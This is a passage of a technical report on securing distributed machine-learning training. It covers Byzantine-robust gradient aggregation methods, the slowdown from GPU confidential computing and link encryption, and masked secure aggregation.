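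These rules also make the server wait for slow workers, because if it used the first gradients to arrive, attackers could always reply first. In dSTAR, a method by Yan and colleagues, the server computes its own gradient on a few examples it holds. It accepts a worker's gradient only if the two are at least as similar as the median gradient and the server's were at the start of training, and it stops waiting after eight acceptances. In their simulation, dSTAR cut the average time between updates from 7.62 to 3.79 seconds. Accuracy stayed above 91% under both attacks. Without an attack, it was also about 91%, roughly three points below plain averaging. The method needs a server with representative data, which a federated server may not have.

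### What discarding good gradients costs

When nobody attacks, every gradient that a rule discards is a good one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the loss as the number of steps averaging needs, divided by the number the rule needs. Averaging m gradients reduces the noise in proportion to m, so a rule that averages m of the n gradients runs at about m/n of the speed. Multi-Bulyan averages n − 2b − 2 gradients at a time, so its speed is

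(n − 2b − 2)/n

With 100 workers and b = 10, this ratio is 0.78, so training takes 28% more steps. At b = 24, the most the rule can handle, training takes twice as many. The paper's abstract gives a higher ratio, (n − b)/n, but the theorem supports only the lower one. The slowdown may be smaller in practice because very large batches give diminishing returns, so discarding part of one matters less.

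Krum uses only one of the n gradients, so in the worst case it needs n times as many steps as averaging them all. Yan and colleagues' test without attackers suggests that discarding the other gradients harms training in practice, as Krum reached 80.4% accuracy and the trimmed mean reached 93.7%.

The number of extra gradients a rule needs does not always match the number of values it discards. Dropping the top and bottom 10% removes a fifth of the values, but for bell-shaped noise about 6% more gradients make up for it, because extreme values provide little information about where the centre is. The median needs about 57% more. Yin and colleagues proved that the median's error keeps falling as honest workers join, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues are too harsh when they describe it as keeping the equivalent of only one gradient. But Yin and colleagues' proof also includes an error term for lopsided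 gradients, which is largest when each worker has few examples. This may explain why the median was visibly less accurate than averaging in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' test with 11 workers and batches of 5 to 50 images, while multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan nearly matched averaging.

### When honest workers have different data

Suppose five honest hospitals send gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0 for one weight. The fifth hospital's gradient differs because it treats mostly children. The correct average is 2.0, but the median and Krum give 1.0 and the trimmed mean gives 1.03. All three rules ignore the fifth hospital for the same reason they ignored the −50 earlier. The error recurs in the same direction at every step, so the final model will serve that hospital's patients badly.

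Larger batches don't help, because the differences between hospitals remain even without noise. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) write ζ² for the average squared difference between each honest worker's true gradient and the overall one. The squared length of the final gradient, which should reach zero, may stop falling at around κ·ζ². For the best rules this is about (b/n)·ζ², which matches a proven lower limit, so no rule can remove it. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) notes that the error of most well-known rules can be as large as the biggest deviation of any honest worker, which is 4.0 in the example.

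Averaging small random groups of gradients before applying the rule makes its inputs more alike. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) notes that the median and Krum satisfy one widely used definition of robustness only with this step. However, one attacker corrupts the average of its whole group. With groups of two, ten attackers among 100 workers can corrupt ten of the 50 averages, raising the corrupted share from 10% to 20%.

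A company that shuffles its data among its own machines can mostly avoid this problem, but it is hard to avoid in federated learning because the participants' data naturally differ.

### Voting on signs

In majority voting, each worker sends only the sign of each gradient entry, and the server returns the sign that most workers sent. The five workers in the first example vote four to one for plus, and the −50 counts no more than −0.1 would. The workers then move each weight by the same fixed amount in the indicated direction. Bernstein and colleagues point out that sending signs uses 32 times less traffic than sending 32-bit gradients, both to and from the server. With 15 cloud machines, majority voting cut the time to train ResNet50 on ImageNet by 25%, but the model did slightly worse on new images.

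They proved that training still converges if fewer than half the workers are adversarial, though the attackers multiply the noise term in the error by 1/(1 − 2α), where α is the fraction of workers that are adversarial. This factor is 1.25 with 10% attackers and 5 with 40%. The proof covers only "blind" attackers, who decide how to distort their gradient before seeing it, for example by always reversing it.

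This restriction can change the outcome of the vote. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are malicious, and the noise on some weight is ten times the true gradient. An honest worker then gets the sign right about 54% of the time, so about 43 of the 80 honest workers vote correctly. Blind attackers who reverse their own noisy gradients vote correctly about 46% of the time, which brings the total to about 52 correct votes, so the correct sign narrowly wins. If the attackers know the correct sign, they can all vote against it, and it loses by about 43 to 57.

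When gradients are skewed, a majority vote on their sign can be wrong even if every worker is honest. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, a gradient entry is 50 in 10% of batches and −1 in the rest. Its average is 4.1, but nine out of ten workers vote for a negative sign. The median of many such workers would also be negative. Bernstein and colleagues found roughly symmetrical noise for the three weights they examined in a small image model.

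### Why a ring makes comparison hard

The ring all-reduce passes on only running sums. With the five values from the first example, the sums are 1.0, 2.1, 3.0, 4.0 and −46. The final sum could also have come from five workers that each sent −9.2, which would make the median −9.2 instead of 1.0. No rule can distinguish these cases using only the total. Rules that resist sabotage need to compare individual gradients, which also makes them hard to run on encrypted gradients.

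Workers can compute a median without a central server if they exchange gradients directly instead of around a ring. Each of the n workers receives everyone's gradient values for 1/n of the weights, computes the medians, and sends them to the others. Each worker sends exactly as much data as in a ring, but it must be able to reach every other worker directly. Each dishonest worker also gets complete control over its own part of the result.

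BRACE, from Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, keeps the ring and uses it to count votes:

1. Each worker replaces every gradient entry with its sign, +1 or −1.
2. The workers add up the signs in a normal reduce-scatter, so that each ends up with the vote totals for one chunk.
3. Each worker turns its totals into decisions: +1 if the total is above a threshold λ, and −1 otherwise.
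4. The decisions, one bit each, travel round the ring until every worker has them all.

If each running total uses m bits, a worker sends (m + 1)/(2m) times as much data as in an ordinary ring with m-bit numbers, or 53% as much when m is 16. The votes of 100 workers have only 101 possible totals, which fit into 7 bits, so a tighter format could cut traffic to 25% of a 16-bit ring's.

Fang and colleagues tested BRACE with 100 simulated participants whose data differed moderately, 20 of them malicious. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The Krum and trim attacks target the rules they are named after, and the adaptive attack targets BRACE.

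| Attack | Ring average | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | Sign voting | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| Random noise | 89% | 27% | 26% | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| Krum attack | 25% | 62% | 29% | 31% | 26% | 24% |
| Trim attack | 42% | 29% | 44% | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Adaptive attack | 39% | 32% | 30% | 36% | 28% | 26% |

BRACE did best or tied for best in every row. In a separate test on pictures of clothing, it withstood attacks when 40% of participants were malicious but failed at 45%. The models were small, though, and an error rate of 24% without an attack is poor for CIFAR-10.

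The threshold, which Fang and colleagues set to 5, also favours minus. With 100 voters, a weight needs at least 53 votes for plus but only 48 for minus. Fang and colleagues attribute BRACE's advantage over plain sign voting to the threshold, but don't explain why it should favour one direction.

BRACE's biggest limitation is that it assumes malicious participants change their gradients before the exchange and then follow the ring's steps honestly. Fang and colleagues suggest a separate integrity system to enforce this. Without one, a single participant could replace a running total of +60 with −60, which would cancel 60 honest votes and add 60 false ones. A neighbour could reject totals larger than the number of voters so far, but −60 would pass that check. The participant who makes the final decision for a chunk could also invert it. BRACE's security therefore depends on the integrity system,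 which the experiments did not test.

### Combining compression with resistance to sabotage

Compression can make similar gradients from honest workers look very different. Suppose two workers have gradients of (3, 2.9) and (2.9, 3), and each sends only its largest entry. The server receives (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are 30 times as far apart as the originals. A rule that guards against outliers then has little basis for telling sabotage from honest work.

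*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) has the server choose the same random gradient entries for every worker at each step, so that it can compare the workers' gradients entry by entry. However, random entries are less informative than the largest ones.

Li, Liu and Yi's method, Byz-DM21, lets workers send their largest entries but applies the compression to changes. The server keeps a record of each worker's gradient. At every step:

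1. The worker updates a running average of its gradients, which smooths out the noise.
2. It updates a running average of that average, which smooths it further.
3. It subtracts the server's current record from the result and sends only the largest entries of the difference.
4. Both sides add those entries to the record.
5. The server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the records of all the workers.

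In the example, suppose both records start at zero and the smoothed gradients don't change between steps. The first worker sends its 3, then its 2.9 at the next step. The second worker also sends its 3 and then its 2.9, but its entries are in the opposite order. After two steps the records are (3, 2.9) and (2.9, 3), and the false disagreement has disappeared.

Smoothing also makes it harder for attackers to hide. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) explains that a better averaging rule alone cannot guarantee robustness against attacks such as A Little Is Enough. According to Li, Liu and Yi, the second average roughly halves the remaining noise when the averages change slowly.

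A second version, Byz-VR-DM21, adds variance reduction. Each worker computes the gradient of the same examples at both the old and new weights, and uses the difference to correct its running average for the change in weights. This doubles the number of gradient computations per step.

Li, Liu and Yi proved that both versions converge when fewer than half the workers are malicious. The number of steps needed to reduce the gradient's length to a small target ε grows as 1/ε⁴ for the basic method and 1/ε³ for the version with variance reduction. Halving the target therefore takes about 16 times as many steps with the basic method and 8 times as many with variance reduction, so the steps that variance reduction saves can eventually outweigh its extra work. When honest workers' data differ, neither version can get below the κ·ζ² limit.

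The main experiment used 20 workers, eight of them malicious, to train a simple binary classifier on a standard tabular dataset. Workers sent 10% of the entries. Under four kinds of attack, both versions reduced the loss faster than three earlier methods that also combine compression with robust rules. There were further tests on images but none on language models. Memory would be a serious obstacle for a large model, because each worker stores three extra lists as long as the gradient and the server stores one for every worker.

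### Having several workers repeat each computation

If several workers compute the gradient of the same examples with the same software, honest results should match exactly. A majority vote can then find the correct gradient even if the data vary widely. A method called DRACO produces exactly the same result as a run without attackers, but it needs 2q + 1 copies of every computation to withstand q attackers, which means 11 times the computing for five attackers.

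In *ByzShield*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy use fewer copies and accept that attackers will corrupt some results. In one arrangement, the server splits each batch into 25 parts and gives five parts to each of 15 workers, so that three workers compute every part. No two workers share more than one part, so two attackers can outvote the honest worker on only one of the 25 parts. The server takes the majority result for each part and then the median across parts, to limit the damage from corrupted results.

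The table shows the largest share of results that attackers could corrupt in this arrangement. The middle column is for a simpler scheme, in which the three workers in each fixed group compute the same part.

| Attackers out of 15 | No repetition | Fixed groups of three | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% |

ByzShield helps a lot against two or three attackers, barely helps against five, and hurts against seven. Repeating work in groups of three is no better than not repeating it if attackers can choose which workers to control.

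Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy also trained an image classifier on 25 cloud machines, with five copies of each computation and three machines using the A Little Is Enough attack. Training took 10.81 hours with ByzShield, 3.14 hours with an ordinary median, and 4 hours with DETOX, a method that uses fixed groups. But ByzShield was on average at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the other two. It is slower because of the extra computing and because each worker sends five gradients per step instead of one.

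*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2023) describes Aspis, a later method that uses the copies to identify attackers. Every pair of workers shares some work, so the server can flag any worker that disagrees with more others than there are attackers. A variant found all the attackers within about five steps when they were chosen at random and had limited ability to collude. But Aspis splits each batch into one part for every possible group of workers. With three copies of each part, and so groups of three, seven workers need 35 parts and 25 workers need 2,300, and each batch must contain at least that many examples.

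According to *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026), repeated computation can completely remove the effect of bad workers, while robust averaging cannot. This requires enough copies of each computation. Honest workers must also produce identical results, or the server must tolerate rounding differences, which gives attackers some room to cheat. The server also has to give the same examples to several workers, so hospitals that cannot share patient data can't use this defence.

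## What does it cost to encrypt gradients between chips?

Encrypting everything that leaves a chip makes training on eight of NVIDIA's recent Blackwell GPUs take 11% to 42% longer, depending on the workload. Encryption probably accounts for only part of the slowdown, because protected GPUs also take longer to start every command and every exchange. A 2025 study measured far larger slowdowns, but it emulated the encryption in software and trained its language models on tiny batches. All of these measurements were made within one server. Training across many servers could slow down more, because protected GPUs can't yet exchange data directly with the network. Researchers have also broken the security of the processors this protection relies on by tampering with their memory hardware.

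### How a protected GPU keeps the weights from the machine's owner

The owner of a cloud machine can normally read a customer's model from the machine's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and proves which software is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that an NVIDIA GPU can provide a TEE only together with a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the owner's software cannot obtain.

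Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the two work together:

1. The CPU starts the virtual machine, which loads the GPU's driver.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret key for exchanging encrypted messages.
3. The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware, using a key that derives from a secret burned into the chip. The CPU signs a similar report on the virtual machine.
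4. The customer checks both reports, a step called attestation. The GPU runs no programs until its report has passed.

In NVIDIA's reference design, the model stays encrypted until this point, when a key server releases the decryption key into protected memory. The weights then stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory, where the chip can compute with them at full speed. That memory is in the same package as the processor, and the hardware blocks outside attempts to read it.

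### Why the chips must authenticate gradients as well as encrypt them

Gradients have to leave the chip package because other GPUs need them. They travel over NVLink, which connects the GPUs, or PCIe, the slower connection between a GPU and the CPU. The machine's owner can tap either connection, and someone who records every averaged gradient can rebuild the model.

NVIDIA encrypts this traffic with a standard method called AES-GCM. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits from the secret key and a message number, then combines the stream with the data. A 1 in the stream flips the matching data bit, and a 0 leaves it alone. For example, data of 1011 and a stream of 0110 give 1101, and applying the same stream again restores 1011. If an attacker flips the first bit in transit, 0101 arrives and the receiver decrypts it to 0011, so the attacker has flipped a bit of the original without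 knowing the key or the data.

One such flip can ruin a training step, because changing an exponent bit can make a gradient enormous. A saboteur therefore doesn't need a predictable result, which Nertney and Mandakolathur think an attacker is very unlikely to get by altering encrypted data.

AES-GCM adds a tag, a short code that the sender calculates from the encrypted message and the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Both sides also count messages and feed the count into the encryption, so the receiver rejects an old gradient that an attacker recorded and resent. Calculating the tag is harder to speed up than encrypting the message. Lee and colleagues point out that a GPU can encrypt many blocks at once, but each step in calculating the tag depends on the one before.

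These protections don't keep the machine's owner from stopping a training run. NVIDIA doesn't try to prevent denial of service, so the owner can still delay messages or cut the power.

### Which links NVIDIA encrypts

NVIDIA introduced GPU TEEs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. When one virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs, the system encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. Anyone who can tap NVLink inside such a server can read the gradients.

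The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt at close to the link's full speed. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a larger system, Vera Rubin NVL72, which protects 72 GPUs as one unit. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA announced this system at the CES trade show in 2026.

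### Counting the cryptographic operations

Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, worked out how much cryptography an all-reduce needs if GPUs protect every message. In a ring of n GPUs, the all-reduce has two phases of n − 1 steps. At each step, a GPU encrypts and tags the chunk it sends, then decrypts and checks the chunk it receives. That makes

2 phases × (n − 1) steps × 2 operations = 4(n − 1)

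operations per GPU. The backward pass starts a separate all-reduce for every bucket of gradients. With k buckets, each GPU performs

4k(n − 1)

operations per training step. ResNet-50, an image model, needs 5 all-reduces, so on four GPUs the total is 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, needs 142, which makes 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704.

The number of operations grows much faster than the amount of data each GPU sends. Going from two GPUs to four triples the operations but raises the data only from 1 to 1.5 times the size of the gradient. The formula therefore predicts the slowdown only if each operation takes about the same time regardless of how much data it handles. That was largely true of the encryption Lee and colleagues used.

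### What the emulation found

On four GPUs, encrypted training took 8.68 times as long as ordinary training on average across six models. ResNet-50 slowed the least, taking 3.29 times as long, while GPT-2-XL took 41.6 times as long. The average must be a geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight, because two of the six models slowed more than 41-fold, and those two alone would bring an arithmetic mean to about 14. On eight GPUs, GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long.

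Lee and colleagues then made the buckets larger, so GPT-2-XL needed fewer all-reduces. The table shows the overhead of the cryptography on two GPUs, relative to one all-reduce at the default setting. The last column is the product of the previous two.

| Data per all-reduce | All-reduces per step | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (default) | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
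| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

Nearly tripling the data in an all-reduce made it take only 8% longer, so sending the same data in fewer, larger exchanges was much faster. Larger buckets leave less chance to overlap communication with computation, but that hardly matters when encryption takes far longer than the backward pass. At the best setting, GPT-2-XL took 1.62 times as long as unprotected training on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. The four-GPU figure is doubtful because Lee and colleagues also report that the larger buckets made protected training 7.31 times as fast, which would reduce the slowdown from a factor of 41.6 to 5.7, not 3.03.

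Encryption slowed training much less under sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model. On two GPUs, the slowdown was 21%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to each exchange carrying only a share of the model, but sharding increases the total traffic, so the smaller number of exchanges seems a better explanation. The sharded run made five exchanges per step, each equivalent to half an all-reduce, so each GPU performed 10 cryptographic operations instead of 568.

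All of these results come from encryption code that Lee and colleagues wrote themselves and ran on the GPUs, because NVIDIA had not released suitable drivers for its own encryption of traffic between GPUs. They compared this emulation with a real protected H100, and training times agreed to within 16% for image models and differed by an average of 1.3% for language models. But that comparison used a single GPU, so it could not validate the emulated encryption of traffic between GPUs, which caused the slowdown.

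### Measurements on real hardware

Two companies published measurements of NVIDIA's own encryption in June 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected training on one server with eight B200 GPUs. It comes from Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in showing that encryption slows training only a little. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) comes from Tinfoil, which serves AI models from TEEs and so has a similar interest, but its figures are less favorable. Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models, either adjusting all the weights or training only small adapters.

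| Training run on eight GPUs | GPU | Source | Each step takes longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 11% |
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit (bf16) | B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 13% |
| Same dense model, 8-bit (FP8) | B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | H200 | Verma and Drean | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, adapters only | H200 | Verma and Drean | 48% |
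| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | B300 | Verma and Drean | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, adapters only | B300 | Verma and Drean | 42% |

Verma and Drean report lost throughput, and the table lists the equivalent increase in step time. For example, a 21% loss of throughput makes each step 27% longer. Each of their figures compares one protected run with one unprotected run.

One of Asad and Grunseid's runs used a dense model with tensor parallelism. The other used expert parallelism, which puts different parts of the model on different GPUs and sends each token to the parts that process it. Both methods make the GPUs wait for each other within layers. Neither run averaged gradients between copies of a model. Encryption might cause less slowdown when GPUs average gradients over the same links, because averaging overlaps more easily with the backward pass.

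Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but their measurements don't rule out other causes. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second. Their table lists this as a 10% loss, but the figures imply about 16%. An all-reduce takes 19% longer at the lower speed. Slower exchanges alone would lengthen a step by 13% only if the GPUs spent about 70% of the step waiting for them.

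Their explanation of the 8-bit result doesn't fit their timings either. They argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But the unprotected 8-bit run took 14.5 seconds per step, longer than the 13.95 seconds of the 16-bit run. Protection added 3.5 seconds to the 8-bit step and only 1.85 to the 16-bit one. One possible cause is that 8-bit training can need extra small exchanges between GPUs to coordinate how they scale their numbers.

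### Delays on every command and exchange

Verma and Drean's results on the H200 are the best evidence that encrypting NVLink is not the main cause of the slowdown. That GPU sends data over NVLink unencrypted, and full fine-tuning still took 22% longer in protected mode. Protected mode also delayed small exchanges by about the same amount on both generations, 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. Large transfers kept 94% of their normal speed on Hopper and 89% on Blackwell. Verma and Drean suspect that the fixed delay comes from NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders can't inspect.

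Protected mode also encrypts the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, so they take longer to issue. The GPU can't start a calculation until it receives the command for it. Verma and Drean found that issuing a command took 26 microseconds on a protected B300, compared with 7.4 normally. This can explain why protected mode slows adapter training more than full fine-tuning. Training an adapter takes less arithmetic but nearly as many commands, so the delays make up a larger share of each step.

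Software can avoid many of these delays by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitates a language model generating text. Protection made each step 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent about 181 separate commands, and 1.04 times as long when it replayed a recording. They did not repeat the test for training. Software may also explain why the two companies' training results differ, since Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, a library designed for large training runs.

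### Why the two kinds of study differ so much

The emulated encryption was much slower than encryption on Blackwell. Lee and colleagues report that unprotected steps took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If GPT-2-XL's step took only 0.2 seconds, the 41.6-fold slowdown added about 8 seconds, or nearly 5 milliseconds for each of the 1,704 operations. Each operation handled a chunk of about 11 MB, so the code encrypted at most about 2 GB per second, while the encrypted all-reduce on Blackwell ran at 156 GB per second. Blackwell's delay of up to 15 microseconds for each of GPT-2-XL's 142 all-reduces would add about 2 milliseconds per step, instead of 8 seconds.

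The workload exaggerated the difference. With GPT-2-XL, each GPU had memory for only one example at a time, so it did little computation before exchanging about 6 GB of gradients. Each step in Asad and Grunseid's dense run took about 14 seconds, so small fixed delays mattered far less.

The count of 4k(n − 1) still holds for a ring that encrypts every message, and larger buckets still avoid some fixed delays. But the 41.6-fold slowdown shouldn't be used to plan a run on current hardware. A slowdown of 11 to 27% is more realistic for training all of a model's weights in 16-bit arithmetic on one server.

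### What stops working under encryption

Blackwell's protected mode stops NVLink switches from adding up data as it passes through them. Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell treats the switches as untrusted, so they don't get the keys, and a switch can't do ordinary addition on encrypted numbers. The GPUs have to do the adding themselves, usually in a ring or tree. When the switches do the adding, each GPU sends its gradient roughly once. In a ring of eight, each GPU sends 1.75 times as much data and also spends computing time on the additions. Hopper keeps addition in the switches because its eight-GPU mode treats them as trusted.

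Losing direct network access could slow large runs more. Normally a network adapter can read gradients straight from a GPU's memory and write them into the memory of a GPU in another server. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode blocks this, so the data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. It passes through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, and the CPU must encrypt or decrypt it in software. They measured about 10 GB per second on this path, with only one CPU core at a time working for each GPU.

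Suppose each copy of a 70-billion-weight model is split across eight GPUs, so that each GPU sends about 35 GB per step to other servers. At 50 GB per second this takes 0.7 seconds. At 10 GB per second it takes 3.5 seconds, or 7 if sending and receiving share one core. These times are estimates, because neither company measured training across servers. Sending gradients during the backward pass could hide some of the delay, and compressing them would reduce it.

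A standard called TDISP should remove the detour by letting a GPU or network adapter access the virtual machine's protected memory directly, with encryption in hardware. The CPU, the GPU and their software all have to support it. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for parts of this system in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June that the hardware and driver support TDISP needs was not yet shipping for their system.

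Protected mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and much of its detailed timing, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Operators use the same tools to find out why a machine is slow, so they may take longer to trace a straggler in a confidential run. A benchmark on healthy hardware can't measure this delay.

### Encrypting traffic between servers

Ultra Ethernet, a networking standard released in June 2025 for AI clusters and supercomputers, includes optional encryption between servers. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, who helped write the standard, describe how this works in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). A management service gives the same secret key to all network adapters in a group, and each adapter can derive its own key from it. The adapters then encrypt and authenticate packets with AES-GCM, and the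 switches between them don't need the key.

Switches still have to report congestion, so the standard does not authenticate their congestion marks. It also lets an overloaded switch forward only a packet's header. An attacker who controls a switch could fake congestion to slow a training run, although they could also slow it by dropping packets.

Encryption adds a 16-byte tag and an 8-byte counter to each packet, which is only about 0.6% extra data for a 4,096-byte packet. The keys need frequent replacement, because one key is safe for only 134 million to 24 billion packets, depending on the security assumptions. An adapter sending 4,096-byte packets at 50 GB per second would reach that limit in 11 seconds to 33 minutes, so the standard provides ways to change keys without interrupting traffic.

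Dedicated encryption circuits could keep up with such speeds. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, an article promoting products from the chip designer Rambus, describes circuits that handle up to 1.6 terabits (200 GB) per second. That figure is a product specification, and speeds in real training may be lower.

Ultra Ethernet's encryption covers data only between network adapters, so a cloud's owner could read gradients on the path between an adapter and a GPU unless TDISP or separate encryption protects them there. It also isn't designed to stop a dishonest worker, because that worker's adapter has a valid key.

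### Attacks on the protected hardware

A GPU TEE relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine, which controls the GPU and holds the keys for communicating with it. Gu and colleagues warn that breaking into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of these virtual machines.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in how NVIDIA's driver communicates with a protected H100, which they reported to the company. The driver encrypted its commands but not some of the accompanying bookkeeping data. An attacker who controls the host could use that data to infer which commands the driver was sending, and could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them. The weaknesses affected control of the GPU and did not expose a model's weights.

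Physical attacks are a more serious problem for rented machines, because the owner has physical access to the hardware. Since 2025, researchers have shown that an inexpensive device placed between a CPU and its memory modules can observe or redirect encrypted memory traffic. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. An owner with such a key could forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the customer's key server would then release the model to it. In ordinary data parallelism, one such machine is enough to expose the whole model, since every worker holds a full copy.

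NVIDIA's stated goals only partly cover such attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say devices attached to PCIe or memory connections should not be able to leak data, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". The GPU's own memory is harder to reach because it sits inside the package. But a customer who worries about the cloud's owner still has to consider who can open the servers.

### Whether large developers train this way

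It is unclear whether any large developer trains its leading models inside GPU TEEs. Verma and Drean mention three projects with partners, none of which involved training a large model from scratch. They measured inference on Llama models with Meta, post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking (a large open model) with the company Workshop Labs, and tools for studying a model's inner workings with the organisation Pour Demain. NVIDIA reports that protected GPUs reach up to 98% of normal speed, but that figure is for inference.

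In August 2026, Meta announced MetaRoCE, a network protocol for clusters that can span several data centres. The announcement describes how the protocol handles congestion and lost packets but does not mention encryption. Meta could still encrypt the traffic at another layer.

Developers who own their clusters have less reason to use TEEs than those who rent, because they don't need to protect the model from the machine's owner. They could still use TEEs to keep weights from employees and intruders. The extra compute would be substantial for a large model. If every step took 13% longer, a run that normally needs 30 million GPU-hours would need about 4 million more.

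## Can a server or switch add up gradients it cannot read?

A server or switch can add up gradients it cannot read if the workers disguise them in a way that still allows addition. The method with the least overhead adds a random number to every gradient entry, chosen so that the random numbers cancel in the total. On a supercomputer, this method kept about 80% of the normal communication speed. General-purpose encryption also works but takes far more data and computing. Neither method hides the total from whoever receives it, and someone who sees every total can copy the model. A dishonest server can also get around the protection by sending different models to different workers.

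### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the gradients but no individual gradient. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version designed for phones that jointly train a model to predict the next word a user will type.

Suppose three workers have values of 5, 7 and 2 for some weight. All arithmetic is modulo 256, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 255. Each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts.

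| Worker | Value | Mask of workers 1 and 2 | Mask of workers 1 and 3 | Mask of workers 2 and 3 | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +200 | +90 | | 39 |
| 2 | 7 | −200 | | +30 | 93 |
| 3 | 2 | | −90 | −30 | 138 |

The server adds 39, 93 and 138 to get 270, which wraps round to 14, the correct sum. It learns nothing about worker 1 from the 39, because a random mask makes every value from 0 to 255 equally likely.

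Real gradients are mostly small fractions, so the workers first have to scale them up and round them to whole numbers. Sapio and colleagues give the example of adding 1.56 and 4.23. Multiplied by 100, these become 156 and 423, and dividing their sum by 100 gives exactly 5.79. With a factor of 10, rounding would change the result to 5.8.

### When a worker drops out

If worker 3 loses its connection before sending its 138, the server gets 39 + 93 = 132 instead of 12, because the masks of 90 and 30 no longer cancel. To prepare for this, every worker splits its secrets into shares and gives one share to each of the others. The usual way is to draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and hand out points on the line. Any two points are enough to find the secret, but one point reveals nothing about it. Curves with more bends require more points. If a worker drops out, the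 remaining workers can give the server enough shares to work out the missing masks and subtract them.

This creates a new danger if worker 3 was just slow, because its 138 may arrive after the server has learned both masks. The server can then calculate 138 + 90 + 30 = 258, which wraps round to 2, worker 3's private value.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each worker add a second mask of its own, which it also splits into shares. The other workers reveal their shares of its pairwise masks if it drops out, or of its second mask if its gradient arrives. They never reveal both, so one mask always remains. A server might still lie, telling some workers that a peer has dropped out and the rest that its gradient has arrived. Guarding against this requires shares from two-thirds of the workers, compared with just over half if the server follows the rules. If the server can also read some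 workers' memory, shares are needed from four-fifths.

### What the masks cost

Masks as long as the gradient would be expensive to exchange, so each pair agrees on a short random seed, and both workers expand it into the same long list of numbers. For n workers and a gradient of k entries, each with R possible values, Bonawitz and colleagues give the data each worker transfers as a multiple of the plain gradient:

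[256·(7n − 4) + k·⌈log₂(n·(R − 1) + 1)⌉ + n] / (k·⌈log₂ R⌉)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The first term is mostly keys and shares. The second is the masked gradient, whose entries need extra bits so that the sum of all n values still fits. The table applies the formula to 16-bit entries.

| Workers | 1 million entries | 100 million entries | 70 billion entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
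| 1,000 | 1.74 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 1.89 | 1.88 |

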